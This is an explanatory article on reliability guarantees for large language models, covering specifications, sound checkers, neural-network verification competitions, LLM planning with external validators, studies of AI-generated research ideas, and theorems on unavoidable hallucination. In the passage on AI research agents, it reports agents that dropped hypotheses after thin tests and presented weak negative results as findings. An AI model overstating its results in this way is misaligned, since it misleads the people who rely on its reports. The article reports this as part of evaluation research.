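# Reliability guarantees for large language models, and the step from plausible ideas to dependable answers

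## What it means to guarantee an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. LLMs answer questions, write program code and summarise documents, and companies build them into other software. Their output is frequently right but sometimes false, and it is equally fluent in both cases, so a reader who does not already know the answer has little in the text to judge it by. A reliability guarantee is a justified claim about when, or how often, an LLM's output is correct. Statistics, software engineering and machine learning all have methods for supporting such claims, but these differ considerably in what they prove and assume.

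### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Software splits the prompt into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers. From these the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: a token i with score zᵢ gets the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The software then draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the draw yields a marker that ends the answer. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the whole answer has the probability

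P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is the probability of that particular wording. If people can phrase a true statement in fifty ways, its probability is divided among all fifty, and a false statement with a single stock phrasing may have a higher probability than any of them. The probability that a claim is true is a different quantity. Such probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. Even perfect calibration doesn't identify which claims are in the false 30%.

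The first and longest stage of training adjusts the network to give high probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes this objective as likelihood rather than truth. A common misconception is a good prediction of what people write. Developers then train the model on sample conversations to behave as an assistant. They usually add a stage in which people compare answers or an automatic test scores them, and the training raises the probability of answers like those that did best.

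These later stages can make correct answers much more common. But they improve an average over training examples, and a model with a high average can still answer a new question wrongly. People who compare answers may also prefer a persuasive error. Softmax never assigns a token zero probability, so wrong continuations stay possible at every step. The software can cut off unlikely tokens, but those aren't necessarily the false ones. The procedure never compares the finished answer with the facts and attaches a result that someone else could check.

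A hallucination is a plausible, confidently worded falsehood in a language model's output. The same loop generates it and the true sentences around it, so nothing in the procedure marks it out. Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, go through the usual remedies: worked examples in the prompt, documents that the software retrieves and adds, and step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They call them all "palliatives", since each lowers the probability of an error and none excludes it. (Theorists have proved, under stated conditions, that some errors persist whatever the training.)

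### Correct relative to what

To prove an answer correct, one must first define what "correct" means. A specification states precisely what counts as a correct output for a given input. For sorting a list of numbers, the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the items of the input, each as often as it occurs there. The second requirement rules out a program that always returns an empty list, which would satisfy the first.

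Sorting also shows how a capable system can satisfy the wrong specification. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested whether language models could sort lists of number words such as "one" and "two" alphabetically, as is usual for text. OpenAI's o3-mini often converted the words into integers and sorted those instead, so its output was in correct numerical order but no longer contained the original items.

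Once a specification exists, a checker can read an input and a proposed output, then accept or reject the output. The checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and complete if it accepts every output that satisfies it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Someone who relies on accepted answers needs soundness, whereas incompleteness only means that some good answers are rejected. For sorting, a few lines of code can achieve both by checking that neighbouring items are in order and that each item appears as often in the output as in the input. The same terms apply to verifiers, which are programs that try to prove properties of other programs. A sound verifier never claims to have proved a false property, and a complete one can prove every true property,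 given enough time.

### Three kinds of assurance on one task

Insertion sort starts with an empty list and inserts each input item just before the first larger item in the list, or at the end if there is none. The empty list is in order. If the list is in order before an insertion, it is still in order afterward, because everything to the left of the new item is no larger and everything to its right is larger. The list has also gained exactly that one item. By induction, the final list satisfies both clauses of the specification for every input.

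That argument is a formal guarantee, meaning a proof that every output of a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. Here, the assumptions are that the items have a consistent order, that the code implements the routine, and that the compiler and machine execute it faithfully. Engineers have written such proofs for large programs. Zhang and colleagues name CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled code is correct, and seL4, the core of an operating system, with proofs of functional correctness and security.

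The proof by induction doesn't carry over to a language model told to sort the list, because no step in the network corresponds to "insert before the first larger item". The model has to be tested instead. Herbold tested seven models on lists of 2 to 256 items, with ten lists for each length and type of content, and checked the format, the order and the items. All seven dropped items from long lists or added new ones. The best, o3-mini, averaged 0.984 out of 1 on the simplest tasks, but this is a composite score, not a failure rate. By Herbold's formula, a perfectly ordered list of 256 items with one item missing scores 0.999, even though the answer is wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced, so the scores are out of date, but the need to count whole answers as right or wrong still applies.

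Suppose a tester gives a current model 1,000 lists and finds 12 of the results wrong. The estimated failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. This measured reliability is evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model will get the next list right. The estimate applies to actual use only to the extent that the test lists resemble the requests users send, known as the system's operational profile.

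A statistical guarantee is a proven limit on how often a system errs, valid only if the stated sampling assumptions hold. For the sorting model, an operator could have the model sort each list several times and use the agreement among the results as a confidence score. The operator then uses calibration lists, whose correct answers are known, to set a threshold below which the system abstains. Abstaining means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or passing the case to a person. This reduces the number of wrong answers, but the system also answers less often. If the operator chooses the threshold by a suitable procedure, a theorem limits the share of new lists that the system gets wrong to, say, 1% on average. The theorem assumes that new lists and calibration lists come from the same source, so it doesn't cover lists ten times as long as the calibration lists. Even when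 that assumption holds, the guarantee allows an average of ten wrong lists in a thousand and doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

The tester's confidence interval depends on a sampling assumption too, so measurement and statistical guarantees differ less than their names suggest. In practice, a tester measures the error rate of the system as it is, whereas someone seeking a statistical guarantee first chooses a tolerable error rate and then adjusts the system until the proof applies.

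The operator can also get a formal guarantee without proving anything about the sorting model, by running the few lines of checking code on every list the model produces and returning only those that pass. Every list that reaches the user is then correct, however the model produced it.

### Why nobody simply verifies the network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, and researchers in neural-network verification do prove things about such functions directly. Their tools meet in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which drew eight teams in the edition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven a year later. Each problem in it, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, consists of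 a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical one concerns an image classifier and a picture of class c. The verifier has to prove that no change of up to ε in any pixel alters the result. Writing s(c, x) for the network's score for class c on image x, the property is

s(c, x) > s(j, x) for every other class j and every image x within ε of the original in each pixel.

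Testing cannot establish this, because there are far too many such images. The leading tools use bound propagation with branch-and-bound. A toy network shows how this works. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, let two neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and let the output be y = 1.5 − a − b. The claim is that y is always positive. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, it finds that y is at least −0.5, which is too low to prove the claim. But a and b are never both 1 for the same x, so the tool branches, splitting the input range at 0. For x ≥ 0, b is 0 and y is at least 0.5. For x ≤ 0, a is 0 and y is also at least 0.5, so the claim holds for every x. Better tools bound a neuron by a straight line instead of a constant. Here a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2, so a + b is at most 1 and y ≥ 0.5 without any split.

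Bounds that are too wide, called over-approximations, keep a verifier sound but leave it unable to prove some true properties. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) treats this as the approach's persistent weakness. Splitting the problem into cases can restore the lost precision, but each split may double the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

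In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network there was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the winner proved all 18 properties posed for it. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The benchmark for image-classifying transformers contains two networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its proposers had cut down to two or three layers. On these α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. A lower-placed tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the proposers had filtered out most of the false properties, so this benchmark was unlikely to expose a tool that reports proofs too readily. On other problems, ACT returned ten wrong or unsupported verdicts. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least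 one such verdict, which can happen when the implementation of a sound method has bugs.

The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one layer at a time because the tools do not yet scale to the whole model.

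The competition's closest benchmark to language is a set of 1,080 problems about two tiny sentence classifiers, one of which detects when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a vector. Each problem asks whether the classifier gives the same class to every point in a box around the vectors of a sentence's paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved this property in 418 problems and refuted it in 662. The refutations may overstate how unreliable the classifiers are, because a refuting point need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the vectors.

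Zhang and colleagues list three obstacles to verifying language models: outputs that vary from run to run, an enormous space of inputs, and the lack of a formal specification. Better tools may overcome the problem of size, but more computing power cannot supply a missing specification. Robustness properties for image classifiers avoid this difficulty by relying on a label that a person has already given the original picture. The verifier shows only that the network's output stays the same for similar pictures, which would also be true of a network that consistently gave them the wrong class.

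A verifier needs the property to be stated as a condition on the network's numerical inputs and outputs. For a question with a short, known answer, one could list the acceptable strings, but anyone who can do that doesn't need the model to answer the question. No such list exists for an open question such as "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" The acceptable wordings have no sharp boundary, and whether a wording is true depends on facts outside the network, some of which change while the parameters stay the same.

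### Repeatable and wrong

Operators can make a model's output nearly repeatable, so that the same input gives the same output, by always taking the most probable token and keeping software and hardware fixed. This makes the output easier to verify and helps with debugging and audits, because errors that recur can be investigated. But it does not necessarily make an answer more likely to be true. If a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.5 and the right year 0.4, random sampling produces the right year two times in five, while always taking the most probable token never produces it.

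The VNN-COMP organisers faced a milder form of the problem when judging whether a tool had really found a counterexample. They ran each candidate in one fixed software environment, which made the verdicts reproducible. Ladner and colleagues concede that a different implementation could still give a different verdict for candidates very close to the boundary, and that fixing the environment does not determine which verdict is right.

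Repeatability also applies only to identical prompts. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. Some of those changes were probably harmless, since a sentence often has several good continuations. But if a question has one right answer and rewording the question changes the model's answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same wording.

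## Deciding whether a task needs an idea or an answer

A model that is right one time in five can be useful for one job and unfit for another. Suppose a programmer asks it why her program crashes. The model lists five possible causes, she tests each in ten minutes, and one of them is the real cause. She spends forty minutes on the four wrong suggestions. Later she asks the model how many years she has to keep her tax records, and she throws away the older files without checking its answer.

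She needed an idea for the crash. A list of many ideas is useful if one of them is good and someone can tell which. She also needed an answer about the tax records, and an answer has to be right when the model gives it.

### Many tries and long chains

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so they contain at least one success with probability

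1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 20% and n = 20, the chance of at least one right reply is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Someone who takes the model's first reply still gets a right one only 20% of the time. The higher figure is useful only if a person or program can recognise a right reply among the twenty. It is also probably too high, because it assumes the tries are independent, and several tries by one model tend to share errors.

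Other tasks need every step to be right, such as a long calculation or a series of commands that each build on the one before. If each step succeeds with probability q, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. Twenty steps at 95% each give 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To get all twenty steps right 99% of the time, the model must get each step right 99.95% of the time.

Checking every step makes a model that gets 95% of steps right adequate for long chains that it would handle poorly without checks. If the check catches every wrong step and the model retries that step until it is right, a 20-step chain takes 20/0.95, or about 21, tries on average, and the result is right.

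### How much of what a checker accepts is right

Most checks are imperfect. Let p now be the rate of good candidates, s the share of good candidates that the checker accepts, and f its false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that it lets through. Of all candidates, a fraction ps are good and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are right is therefore

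ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If p = 1%, s = 1 and f = 1%, then among 10,000 candidates, 100 are good and the checker accepts them all. It also accepts 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong, even though it rejects 99% of wrong candidates.

The formula is easier to use as odds. Among accepted outputs, the ratio of right to wrong is p/(1 − p) multiplied by s/f. A checker with s equal to f adds nothing, since it accepts good and bad candidates equally often. A sound checker has f = 0, so everything it accepts is right, however rare good candidates are. Between these extremes, improving either the model or the checker helps. In the example, raising p to 20% would make 96% of accepted outputs right, while cutting f to 0.1% instead would make 91% right.

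Good candidates can be very rare on hard problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open in an online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and human experts then evaluated the results. They classed 13 conjectures as addressed, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. The survey warns against reading 13 in 700 as a success rate, because it mixes proofs with literature searches and some "open" labels were out of date. Five new solutions are still valuable to mathematics if experts are willing to sift for them, but the same system would be little use to someone who needed a proof of one particular conjecture by a deadline.

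### Idea generators without guarantees

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made this division of labour into a general position on language models. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models can neither plan by themselves nor check their own plans. They regard the models as approximate sources of knowledge that can propose candidates for external critics to accept or reject, and they call systems built this way LLM-Modulo. Any guarantee of soundness comes from the critics, but completeness depends on the model, because the system can't return a plan that the model fails to propose.

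They attribute the many contrary claims to people confusing knowing about plans with making one. A model asked for a wedding plan will name the venue, the invitations and the caterer, and this looks like planning because nobody executes the text as written. The hard part is ordering the actions so that none undoes what another needs.

The evidence came largely from automated planning, where a task consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. In Blocksworld, the standard toy example, an arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and the goal is to build a particular stack. The specification is complete, so a program called VAL can check any plan step by step.

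Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues used such tasks to test the same models in both jobs in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). They first treated each model's plan as a final answer. GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced valid plans for 206 of 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, and for 28 of 200 tasks about delivering packages. It averaged about 12% over all the domains. Of 50 people who each tried one Blocksworld task, 39 succeeded.

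The researchers then renamed the actions and conditions, so that "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The logic of the tasks stayed the same, so the change would not affect a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 renamed tasks when the prompt included a worked example, and one when it did not. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's earlier successes probably came from matching familiar patterns.

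GPT-4's faulty plans were more useful as ideas for a planner to repair. The team gave them to LPG, which revises a draft plan until it is valid. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. The finished plans were somewhat longer than those LPG built from an empty plan, but all were valid because LPG is sound. On the renamed tasks, GPT-4's drafts gave no advantage over an empty plan.

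In another experiment, VAL pointed out the errors in each plan and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. The team chose 50 tasks from each domain that GPT-4 had previously failed. With feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 in Blocksworld and 35 in package delivery, usually after three or four rounds, but only 5 of the renamed tasks. So a sound checker helped GPT-4 correct most of its failures only where it already had reasonable ideas.

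GPT-4's suggested plans helped people less than they helped LPG. The 48 participants who saw the suggestions were not significantly more accurate or faster than the 49 who worked alone. Three accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of those three submitted it as their own plan. The acceptance rate among people shown a wrong plan was probably higher than 3 in 48, since some of the 48 suggestions would have been correct.

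Kambhampati and colleagues also report a test in which GPT-4 criticised its own attempts to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 was no better at judging colourings than at producing them, and self-criticism lowered its score because it rejected correct colourings it had already found and went on to produce wrong ones. In the formula, its s was too low and its f too high for the check to help.

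### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they reply, now do better than the 2023 results. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several on 360 new tasks from eight domains. These tasks were much harder than the earlier ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner in the comparison, solved 234. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

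Renaming still did some harm, but far less. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training. But on the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models merely retrieve plans, and the flat claim that they can't plan no longer holds.

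Corrêa and colleagues state that planning with a language model is neither sound nor complete, and they ran every plan through the validator VAL and discarded those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved, about a third, and Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner, left 126. When a conventional planner fails, it returns no plan, whereas a language model can return an invalid plan that looks like a valid one. That difference matters more than the eleven-task gap to anyone who executes the plans without checking them.

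The average also hides large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where the conventional planners solved between 28 and 34. The language models also need large clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy than the conventional planners, which typically need only seconds on a single processor core.

### Research ideas before anyone tries them

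Nobody has a VAL for research ideas. People have to judge a proposal by reading it, or spend weeks finding out whether it works.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing with the same number from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The topics matched, a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the system had written them. The experts rated the system's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84, and slightly less feasible, though not significantly so. Most of the researchers had thought of their ideas on the spot, and on average they placed them in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the study didn't test their best work.

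The system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and picked the best, and a low success rate should matter least with this method. But only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. If the rest are near copies, the n in 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is closer to 200 than to 4,000, and further tries add very little.

Picking the best ideas was harder still. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and tested whether one group's scores predicted which ideas the other had put in its top or bottom quarter. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best model judge agreed with the experts 53% of the time. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, but suppose a judge correctly classified 56% of good ideas and 56% of bad ones. The ratio s/f would be 0.56/0.44, or about 1.3. If one idea in ten were good, about one in eight of those the judge accepted would be good, so they would hardly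 be worth reading.

Later evaluations of model judges are no more encouraging. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 comparisons that active researchers made between pairs of ideas, and tested 14 models against them. The models' preferences persistently differed from the researchers', especially on feasibility. *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 generated ideas with papers that appeared after the cut-off for the literature the generating systems could use. Ideas that a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper (correlation −0.29). This is weak evidence about quality, because a good idea may never be published, but it is a reason to be wary of high novelty scores from a model.

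### The same ideas after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had experts carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from the model and 19 from people. The researchers could change experimental details but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind. The table gives the mean scores of the same ideas before and after this work, on a scale of 1 to 10.

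| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up lower on all four, but that final difference is not statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The study supports the conclusion that the model's early lead disappeared, but it is too small to establish that the model's ideas were worse.

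One reason is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work. Reviewers' written comments on the finished projects focused much more on results, missing comparisons and the computing power required. The people carrying out the projects had also replaced costly human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models and came from a 2024 system, so the drops may differ in size in other fields or with newer models.

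More recent work shows the same pattern. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from literature up to the end of 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their methods. Eleven reviewers also scored 96 proposals and 96 papers on a 100-point scale. The proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success.

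The reviewers did not know the source of each document, but they labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, and that suspicion could have lowered the scores. Published papers have an advantage too, because researchers tend to write up what worked. Most of the six models were small or openly available, so the 20 points are weak evidence about the strongest models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did use a leading model and had it do the research as well. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent, a program in which a model plans and acts through software tools. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

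Both authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The agents also did the engineering, running hundreds of experiments with only some logistical help. But the finished papers didn't turn these good ideas into good answers, and the authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within about ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, and had then presented weak negative results as findings. One reviewer called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal works.

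Each agent had a checker, a reviewing model to which it could send drafts. The reviewing model never accepted one, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the reviewing model could recognise good research, because it saw no good paper. It may reject everything, in which case both f and s would be zero.

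A repeat of one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways. The evidence still covers only two questions, and the graders had their own solutions in mind and knew an AI had written the papers. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team plans to test newer models on more papers.

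### Questions that sort a task

The subject of a request doesn't settle whether it needs an idea or an answer. Three questions about the use of the output do.

The accuracy a task needs depends on how much harm a wrong output would do. If a right output gains the user G and a wrong one loses L, acting without a check is worthwhile on average only when pG > (1 − p)L, where p is the probability that the output is right. At 95% accuracy, the loss must be less than 19 times the gain. A bad suggestion for a product name wastes a few seconds of reading, so almost any accuracy will do. If a wrong output can ruin a company or injure someone, 95% is far too low, and an average may be the wrong standard anyway, because the person harmed doesn't receive the gains from the other cases.

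A task can tolerate more errors if they show before they do harm. When code crashes on its first run, the programmer sees the failure and asks the model again. Code that rounds every invoice down by a cent runs without crashing, and its owner may not find the error until the end of the year. The rounding error does more harm even if the model makes both mistakes equally often. A false date in a fluent answer is usually more like the rounding error, since a reader can easily miss it.

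The choice depends partly on who can check the output and how long checking takes. On average, it takes 1/(ps) candidates to get one that is both good and accepted, where p is the share of candidates that are good and s is the chance that the check accepts a good one. Suppose one research idea in ten is good and the only reliable check is to carry it out, which took 103 hours in the study by Si and colleagues. Finding each good idea would then take over 1,000 hours. Reviewers in their earlier study read a proposal in about half an hour but could barely tell good ones from bad. The plan validator VAL checks plans for moving blocks automatically, so a user can generate hundreds.

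People who ask a question because they don't know the answer are often badly placed to check the response, but they may still be able to look the answer up. If the programmer with the tax records had spent five minutes on the tax authority's website before she threw anything away, a wrong number from the model would have wasted only five minutes of her time.

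## Errors that training cannot rule out

Theorists have proved two kinds of result that bear on whether better training could make checking answers unnecessary. One comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do, and concerns whether a model could be right about everything. The other comes from statistics and sets a minimum error rate for certain facts, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Neither proves that language models will always hallucinate, although people often cite them as proof.

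### A truth that contradicts every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computable function, a program that accepts any string of text, always stops, and returns another string. They assume that every input s has exactly one correct output, f(s), and call f the ground truth. The trainer can give the model as many pairs of inputs and correct outputs as they like. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one input wrong. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes every wrong output, plausible or not.

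The proof uses diagonalisation, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, which a program can write out one after another. Such a list can contain every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which includes all current language models.

Each model changes as it trains, so it has one version before it sees any training pairs, another after one pair, and so on. Xu and colleagues merge all the versions into a single list by giving model i after j pairs the position k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j. They also list every possible input as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The table shows the first three versions, v₀ to v₂, with invented answers to the first three inputs, and two truths that contradict them.

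| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| v₁ | 2 | **2** | 5 |
| v₂ | 9 | 0 | **3** |
| Truth that differs from each version once | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Truth that differs from each version infinitely often | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Adding 1 to each diagonal entry (in bold) gives the simpler truth. Then v₀ is wrong on s₀, v₁ is wrong on s₁, and in general every version vₖ is wrong on input sₖ.

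Because one error per version might seem harmless, the other truth is built to make each version err repeatedly. Its value for each input sₖ differs from the answers of versions v₀ to vₖ, which are the entries down to the diagonal. In the table, that value is the largest of those answers plus 1. For s₂ the answers are 1, 5 and 3, so the truth is 6. So v₀ is wrong on every input, v₁ is wrong from s₁ onwards, and vₖ is wrong on sₖ and all later inputs.

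The version at position k has trained on at most k pairs, so if the pairs arrive in the order of the inputs, its answers depend only on values of f that come before f(sₖ). This numbering keeps the construction from being circular, even though the versions train on values of f, which in turn depend on the versions.

Each truth is also computable. To find f(sₖ), a program runs the first k + 1 versions on sₖ and picks an output that differs from theirs as required. The argument also covers any single computable model, however slow, since one model is a list of length one, but the truth that the model gets wrong depends on the model. No single computable truth can make every computable model err, because the program that computes that truth is itself a model that is never wrong about it.

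As a corollary, Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot eliminate all its own errors. A model that reasons step by step or reviews its own answers is still a program of the same kind, so there is some truth that it also gets wrong.

### Why the theorem says little about ordinary questions

The proof defines truth as whatever the listed models don't output, so this truth has no subject matter. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination must be inevitable in the real world too. This step is weak because the theorem shows that each model fails on some truth, which may not be the one a user cares about. For example, insertion sort is a computable function that sorts every list correctly, so the theorem cannot rule out a language model that does the same.

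The proof applies to any program that learns from examples, whether or not it uses neural networks, tokens or text. It therefore cannot explain why language models invent facts or why some do so more often than others.

Xu and colleagues say their theorem covers only models that learn about f from input–output pairs, and not systems that get information about f in another way, such as from a database. It also leaves out errors on problems that a model is able to compute. They concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but once it answers a question outside its training data, some possible truth would make that answer wrong.

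Their list of tasks that take too long to compute is more useful in practice. One is to write out every string of n characters over a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of them, which is over a trillion for n = 40, so a model whose running time grows only as a power of n must fail when n is large enough. Another is to decide whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such model can do this correctly for every formula. People do pose problems like these, and more training data would not remove the limit.

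### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. This ground truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would make no errors. They object that users are affected by the probability of an error, which can be very small even when the set of inputs that cause errors is infinite.

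Suppose users ask s₀ with probability 1/2, s₁ with probability 1/4, s₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. The diagonal construction makes version 20 wrong on s₂₀ and every later input. There are infinitely many of these inputs, but their total probability is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

Let μ be the probability distribution of users' requests, and let F(s) be the nonempty set of acceptable outputs for input s. The hallucination probability of a model h is the chance that h(S) is not in F(S) when S is a random request from μ. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a single training procedure can push this probability below any chosen level ε, with as much confidence as desired, for every F and μ.

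The proof assumes that the training inputs are drawn independently from μ, the distribution of requests in actual use, that every training output is acceptable, and that there are enough training pairs. Calculating in advance how many pairs are enough also requires knowing, for any given length, a lower limit on the share of requests no longer than that.

The procedure in the proof is a rote memoriser. It stores every training pair, returns the stored output when given the same input again, and otherwise returns an empty string. This works because very long requests are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so enough training data will include nearly all the short requests that users are likely to make.

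The amount of training data that suffices in the proof is enormous. If inputs use a 27-character alphabet and slightly more than 99.5% of requests have at most 20 characters, the proof's formula gives more than 10³⁴ training pairs for a hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, for any training procedure, the worst-case requirement grows exponentially unless one assumes something about the truth or the language. They don't take this as an estimate of what real models need, and they conclude that a theory of practical training has to use the regularities of natural language.

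Their result shows that the diagonal theorem doesn't explain the errors people see in use. If a deployed model is often wrong, the cause must lie in its data, its algorithm or the available computing power. But the proof doesn't show that any feasible training method makes errors rare. The memoriser's stored answers are all acceptable, so its only failures are empty replies, which most users would regard as abstentions rather than errors.

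Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that how small an error probability must be to count as negligible depends on the use. They compare this to data compression, where engineers accept a tiny risk of losing information. At one error per million requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day would return a thousand wrong answers daily.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

The diagonal argument doesn't give an error rate for any real subject. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derive one in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) by comparing the task of generating valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid. They prove that a model that imitates its training text closely enough must make errors when generating text if it cannot judge validity well.

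The judging task works as follows. Flip a fair coin. On heads, draw a text from the source of the training data, which contains no errors. On tails, pick one of the possible errors, each with equal probability. The model has to classify the text as valid or not, and its own probabilities serve as the test: a text counts as valid if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

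err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

A small example with birthdays gives each symbol a value. It covers 1,000 people and all statements of the form "this person was born on this date", with 365 possible dates. The 500 well-known people account for 80% of the birthday statements in the source, and the model has learned their birthdays. The other 500 are obscure and account for the remaining 20%, and none of their birthdays happened to be in the training sample. The model writes about the obscure people as often as the source does and picks their dates at random.

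| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | The valid texts; \|V\| is their number | 1,000 true statements |
| E | The plausible errors; \|E\| is their number | 364,000 false statements |
| p | The probability distribution of the training source | 80% well-known people, 20% obscure people, all true |
| p̂ | The probability distribution of the model's output | The same shares, with random dates for obscure people |
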